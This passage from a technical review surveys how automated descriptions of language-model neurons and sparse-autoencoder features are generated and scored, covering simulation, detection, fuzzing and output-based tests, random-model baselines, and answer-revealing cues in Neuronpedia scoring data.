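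Lee and colleagues also used OpenAI's 19 *neuron puzzles*, each an invented activation pattern with a known correct description. The puzzles serve the same purpose as planted cues in tests of attribution methods. With both describers, Summary and Highlight Summary came closer to the correct descriptions than the original list did, but with so few puzzles the differences were only borderline statistically significant.

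OpenAI's original format is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of model internals, has a page called *oai_token-act-pair* that lists descriptions GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote from token–activation pairs.

### SAE features, detection and fuzzing

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, much of the later work describes features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that converts a model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original state from that list. Each position in the list is one feature, and the number there is the feature's activation. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing. But the SAEs for a single model can have tens of millions of features, so the resources needed to describe and test each one matter even more than they did for neurons.

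*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presented a free version of the procedure for SAE features. The describer, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, received 32-token excerpts with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed afterwards. This is close to Lee and colleagues' longest prompt. Asking the describer to reason step by step did not improve the descriptions much.

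The choice of excerpts made a bigger difference. The strongest examples produced short, specific descriptions that often missed weaker activations. Examples from the whole range produced descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Bills and colleagues had found that weaker examples lowered the score, but their test texts included the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues warn that relying on the strongest examples for testing affects which descriptions score well.

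They also questioned whether a simulator needs to predict a number for every token. An SAE feature is zero on almost all tokens, so most of the variation in its activations is between active and inactive. A good description should therefore let a reader tell the two apart. Yes-or-no questions can test this and require much less output from the judge.

In *detection*, a judge model receives the description and several unmarked texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. *Fuzzing* also tests where in the text the feature activates. The judge receives texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the wrong examples, the text activates the feature, but the marks are on randomly chosen tokens where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for "words related to American football positions, specifically the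 tight end position".

| Text | Marked words | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss | tight end | Yes |
| You should know this about offensive line coaches | about | No |
| running backs," he said. .. Defensive end | running backs; end | Yes |

The last answer depends on how the judge reads "specifically". A running back is not a tight end, so a judge who took the word literally would answer "no" and the description would lose a point.

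Each fuzzing question has a correct answer, unlike people's ratings of a highlight's plausibility, because the real marks come from measured activations. That answer depends only on where the feature is active, so fuzzing doesn't test whether the feature affects the model's output.

A simple percentage of correct answers can mislead when the examples are unbalanced. Chen examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia that had 20 active examples and 5 inactive ones for each feature. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time. Chen therefore uses *balanced accuracy*:

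balanced accuracy = (share of right marks accepted + share of wrong marks rejected) / 2

The judge that always answers "yes" accepts all the right marks and rejects none of the wrong ones, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

Using both tests can reveal more about a description than either alone. In examples from Paulo and colleagues, a description of a feature for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, for first-, second- and third-person pronouns, scored 0.90 and 0.70, so the judge recognised the texts better than the tokens. A vague description that covered names, places, ideas and concepts scored only 0.68 and 0.56.

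Overall, Paulo and colleagues found SAE features much easier to describe than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons at each token. Some features were easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. One feature, with a detection score of 0.6, had no simple description in terms of its input but caused the model to write words associated with reputation. For such features, they proposed *intervention scoring*, which changes the feature's activation and tests whether the description fits the text the model then writes.

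Researchers still use the older simulation score alongside these tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it as one of four measures for SAE features, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. The paper describes the predictions as one number per token, but its printed prompt calls for a number for each "text". If these texts are longer than a token, it is easier to score well on this version than on the original, much as detection is easier than fuzzing.

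### Training a model to describe its own features

All these methods work out a feature's meaning from marked text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues instead give the describer the feature itself. A feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and that direction is a list of numbers, like a word's embedding. Li and colleagues insert the list into a prompt in place of a word and ask what kind of input activates the feature. They train the describer to answer with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. After training, it can describe a new feature without example texts.

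Li and colleagues tested whether a model can describe its own features better than another model can. All the features came from Llama 3.1 8B, and the 1,550 in the test set were not in the training data. A judge model compared each new description with the existing one, and a simulator tested whether the new description predicted the feature's activations. They also tested the describing models on complete internal states, which are unlike anything in those models' training.

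| Describer | Similarity to existing description (out of 100) | Simulation score, new features | Simulation score, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 63.9 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained after aligning its states | 74.1 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
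| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Existing descriptions | 100 | 0.43 | – |

The trained model had a higher simulation score than the existing descriptions. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in those descriptions, which training on many examples can partly average out. The model also reached 71% to 89% of its final results with only 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

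Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way that other models can't. But Llama 3 8B, the previous version, described Llama 3.1's features just as well. The much larger 70-billion-parameter model did badly at first, but improved greatly once the researchers trained a layer to translate the small model's states into its own format. Success seems to depend on how similar the two models' internal states are, and a model is naturally most similar to itself. That gives it a practical advantage in describing its own features, but this is a more modest claim than self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained describer is no longer quite the same model as the one it describes.

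They then applied the method to a question about highlights, namely whether removing certain words from the input would change the model's answer. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to the end of multiple-choice questions and trained describers to predict what Qwen3 8B would answer without it. After training, Qwen predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83.4% of cases, while a Llama model with the same training predicted Qwen's behaviour exactly in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 8.9% of cases. It predicted that its answer would change 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed in about half of cases.

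A language model can therefore learn to predict the result of an erasure test on its own input, which untrained models did badly. But the hints were easy to recognise because they all had the same form and came at the end of the question. A model that has learned to detect the influence of "Hint: B" may still fail to detect that its assessment of a film depended on Steven Seagal's name.

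## What a neuron description's score does and does not show

A description with a simulation score of 0.9 can still be wrong about how the neuron behaves on other texts, or about what it does to the model's output. OpenAI tests each description on only a few texts, weighted towards those where the neuron is most active.

### Patterns that change with the corpus

Researchers usually take a neuron's strongest examples from one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared examples from four. BERT can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the final layer's list as a neuron. These are the sentences that activated neuron 221 most in three of the collections.

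| Collection | Strongest examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Events introduced by a date, such as 15 September 1940 |
| Novels | A character taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have described the neuron as responding to song meanings, and more Quora questions would have seemed to confirm that description.

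The annotators in this study looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a neuron had been used to choose them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen using neurons but in only 14% of random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and patterns also appeared in 82% of the sets chosen using random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron stands for one concept.

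Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar lists of numbers, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its numbers. The Quora questions furthest along a direction are therefore a different kind of text from the sentences in novels that are furthest along it.

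Some neurons did track something more general. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none.

The study covers whole sentences in one model from 2018. Later descriptions concern single marked tokens, which narrow down the possible patterns more than marked sentences do. The advice to check a description on more than one corpus is still worth following, because the check takes little effort and a description based on one corpus may describe the corpus instead of the neuron.

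### Texts that fit a description without activating the neuron

In their 2023 assessment of OpenAI's descriptions, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description. This gave two measures:

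precision = share of fitting texts that activate the neuron

recall = share of activating texts that fit the description

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so the descriptions contained some information about their own neurons. But more than a third of the texts that fit a neuron's description failed to activate it, and half of the texts that activated it didn't fit the description. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

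One neuron was described as "days of the week", but it was also active at names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and the days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. It may have responded to a certain kind of phrase beginning with "on", which days of the week often complete. Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it was about as active at "drastic" and "major" as at "negligible" and "minor".

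Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how the simulation score can miss such errors. The neuron is active only at "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts in OpenAI's test would all contain "2000", so the description predicts them perfectly. The error can appear only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is

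1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.005

The description will therefore usually get a perfect score, although its precision is only 0.50 if the test covers both years equally.

Vague wording also makes some descriptions hard to prove wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", and a reader can't tell whether a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

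The recall figure may somewhat understate the quality of the descriptions, because the test counted any activation above zero. OpenAI claimed only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so weak responses to many unrelated words would lower recall without contradicting that claim. The low precision is harder to attribute to the test.

More capable describers can make the same kind of mistake. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of SAE features by having a language model write new texts from them and measuring how strongly the texts activated the features. GPT-5 had described one Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer, the describer they trained, described the same feature as titles of films that include the word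 "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles reached an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value that Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature. This is one of two examples chosen to show the new method's strengths, but GPT-5's description is clearly too broad.

### What a unit does to the output

Even a description with perfect precision and recall would show only where a unit is active. To test what neurons do, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter reruns the prompt but gives certain neurons the activations they have when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

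They built real tasks of this kind for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. In each task, they swapped between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by how well a description of the concept scored for each neuron, or by how selectively each neuron was active at the relevant words in the task.

Using descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It worked better for numbers, but still much less well than choosing by selective activity. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. No single neuron changed the output in any of the tasks.

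The success of selective activity shows that where a neuron is active gives some clue to what it does. The descriptions seem to have lost much of that information. However, the comparison favours selective activity, because this method used words from the test itself, while GPT-4 had to write a general description of each neuron.

A feature's inputs and outputs can also have different meanings. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description based only on the marked text would miss the connection to war.

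They propose two ways to describe a feature by its effect. The cheaper one, *VocabProj*, applies the model's own final step to the feature's direction v:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

W is the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for each possible next token, and LayerNorm rescales that state just before W is applied. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other method, *TokenChange*, holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 short texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

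The researchers compared these with descriptions from strongly activating texts in two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the model being studied writes three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with a random feature amplified instead, a different one for each set. A judge has to choose the set that matches the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

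Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of information generally did best on both. The output-based methods also helped find texts that activate some "dead" features, which had seemed inactive because no text in the corpus had triggered them.

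Both tests are lenient in some ways. A description passes the input test even if the feature's activation averages 0.2 on texts that fit the description and 0.1 on the others. The output test forces the feature to a high activation at every token, which may cause effects the feature doesn't have in normal use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit this by controlling how far the amplification moves the model's predictions.

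He and colleagues used the same two tests on newer describers, with 300 features per layer. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 descriptions come from Neuronpedia.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
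| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input score in every row, by 5 to 21 points. The output score rose by at most 7 points and fell by 2 in one row. A model that reads marked text better is evidently better at describing what activates a feature, but improves less at describing what the feature does. In the last row, all three output scores are close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

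SAEExplainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, another model writes texts from each, and training favours descriptions whose texts activate the feature strongly. This training also improved the output scores. But when He and colleagues let SAEExplainer choose from ten candidates instead of two, its descriptions became better at producing activating texts and worse on the output test. They suggest that selecting for high activations makes descriptions too narrow. In the deepest layers they tested in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the input score stayed above 80% while the output score fell to its lowest level.

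### Features from models that have learned nothing

A score also needs a baseline, as ERASER's comparison with random words showed for attribution methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose internal values were random. These models had learned nothing from text, so their features couldn't be concepts the models had learned. In many settings, descriptions of these features still scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. The result held across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the models.

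A likely reason is that even a random network responds similarly to the same word each time. An SAE can then find a feature that is active at "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" will describe it accurately, even though the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

A high average score can't establish that an SAE has found what the model learned to compute, though this doesn't mean that trained models' features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend testing random models routinely and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is easier to get by accident than one for, say, sarcasm.

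### Scoring well without reading the description

In an October 2026 preprint, Chen asks how much of a score someone could get without reading the description. A similar question arose with SNLI, where a classifier can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone.

The main evidence comes from fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit a description. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small. Two steps in preparing the activating and non-activating texts revealed the correct answers to the judge.

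The first step was cropping. The software cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was strongest, so the strongest token was in the centre, at position 9, in 91.3% of cases. The second was marking. In activating texts, the software marked every token with at least 30% of the highest activation, which nearly always included the centre. In the other texts, it chose positions at random but restarted the random number generator each time, so it kept choosing the same positions. These almost never included the centre. With invented positions, the test might look like this:

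| Text | Marked positions | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text A | 9 | Yes |
| Activating text B | 9, 10 | Yes |
| Other text C | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |
| Other text D | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |

A rule that outputs "yes" whenever position 9 has a mark, without using the description or even the words, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had served as judges, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, averaged 0.838.

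The number of marks is another cue. The software based the number of marks in the other texts on the average number of active tokens in the activating texts. That average included weakly active tokens, which the software left unmarked in the activating texts. The other texts therefore had 3.6 marks on average, while the activating texts had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

Changing the software changed the cues but did not remove them. In newer runs for a Gemma model, the texts are 127 tokens long and the strongest token can appear anywhere, so the centre rule's score falls to 0.552, close to guessing. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges, although this covers only 27 runs for 12 features. The current version of delphi, the public software for fuzzing, no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks one particular position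 in the wrong examples, so answering "yes" when that position is unmarked scores 0.978.

OpenAI's simulation data has a different cue, which is that its files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. The average simulation score was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

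This works because the score pools the tokens from all the texts. Suppose there are two texts of four tokens, with activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 in the first and 0 throughout the second. Predicting 1 for the whole first text and 0 for the whole second text gives a correlation of

4 / √(56 × 2) = 0.38

The prediction contains no information about which token activates the neuron, only about which text does.

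### Whether the judges used the cues

The comparisons need some caution because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marked positions in the non-activating texts were instead different each time, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above the judges' 0.838. But it would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule is safer because it doesn't depend on those positions.

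Chen devised the rule for OpenAI's data after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. The result shows that someone can beat a score of 0.160 without knowing what the neuron means.

The fuzzing judges also showed little sign of using the centre cue. Chen found only 16 texts for each of three judges where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, but the judges got most of them right. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts, which had an unmarked centre, and rejected all of the other 5, which had a marked centre. It is less clear whether the judges used the counting cue, because they tended to do better on features where counting also worked better.

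An SNLI classifier trains on thousands of labelled examples and can learn a shortcut from them, but the fuzzing judges didn't train on these items. Chen did train a small model on the cropped texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. A version that received no descriptions reached 83% of the full model's score, and the full model lost 63% of its score on texts without the centring cue. The risk of learning a shortcut is therefore greater for judges trained on such data.

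The cues haven't been shown to change which features rank highest. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed answers, to score 49 features on the cropped texts and on ordinary web text cut at random points. The average simulation score was 0.478 on the cropped texts and 0.331 on the randomly cut texts, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the randomly cut texts. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two sets of texts also differed in length and in how many texts activated the feature, so the cropping may not explain the whole drop. With one judge and 49 features, the test could easily have missed a moderate change in the ranking.

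### Repairing the tests

The simplest remedy for the centring cue is to cut texts at random points. On such texts, guessing the best single position for every feature scored 0.015. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with descriptions shuffled between features. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when it was given the wrong descriptions. These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about where features are active, and the shuffled comparison is easy to add to any study.

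For fuzzing, Chen proposed copying the marked positions from a randomly chosen activating text onto each non-activating text. Chen proved that any rule using only the marks would then get a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on average, but didn't build the test.

For simulation, one can subtract each text's average from its activations and predictions before calculating the correlation. In the two-text example, the rule's predictions all become 0, so it gets no credit. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, GPT-4's correlation was still 0.143 after this correction. Its predictions therefore contained some information about individual tokens, even though the simple rule had a higher overall score.

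Researchers who recompute activations also have to match the original input format, because an accurate description could fail if it is tested against the wrong activations. GPT-2's usual setup for SAEs puts a special token at the start of the text. Chen's activations on the cropped texts had a typical correlation of 0.978 with Neuronpedia's values when the token was included, but only 0.082 without it.

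### Evaluating features without descriptions

When a description scores badly, the feature may have no clear pattern, or the describer may have missed it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by testing features without descriptions. In its *intruder detection* test, a judge sees five texts with marked tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

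Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE features from a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% on texts with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). Claude generally did slightly worse than the people, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too obscure for people to see.

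A variation tests whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five texts activate the feature, but one activates it more strongly or more weakly than the others. When four texts had the strongest activations and one had the weakest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model found the odd one 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations had looked alike, the model would have had to guess, and would have been right about 20% of the time.

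Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less compute, which checks whether a small model gives activating texts similar embeddings. Its scores correlated with people's intruder scores at 0.48, compared with 0.84 for a large language model's scores. They think the small model's embeddings reflect the marked tokens too little.

Intruder detection addresses one of the cues that Chen found, because the intruder gets about as many marks as the average activating text. Other cues may remain. For example, if a feature is usually active at several neighbouring tokens, scattered marks on the intruder could reveal it. The test is still based on where a feature is active, so a feature with no effect on the output can pass, and a feature for the word "Tuesday" in a random network probably would too. The test also doesn't show users of Neuronpedia whether the description on the page is right,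 because it doesn't use descriptions.
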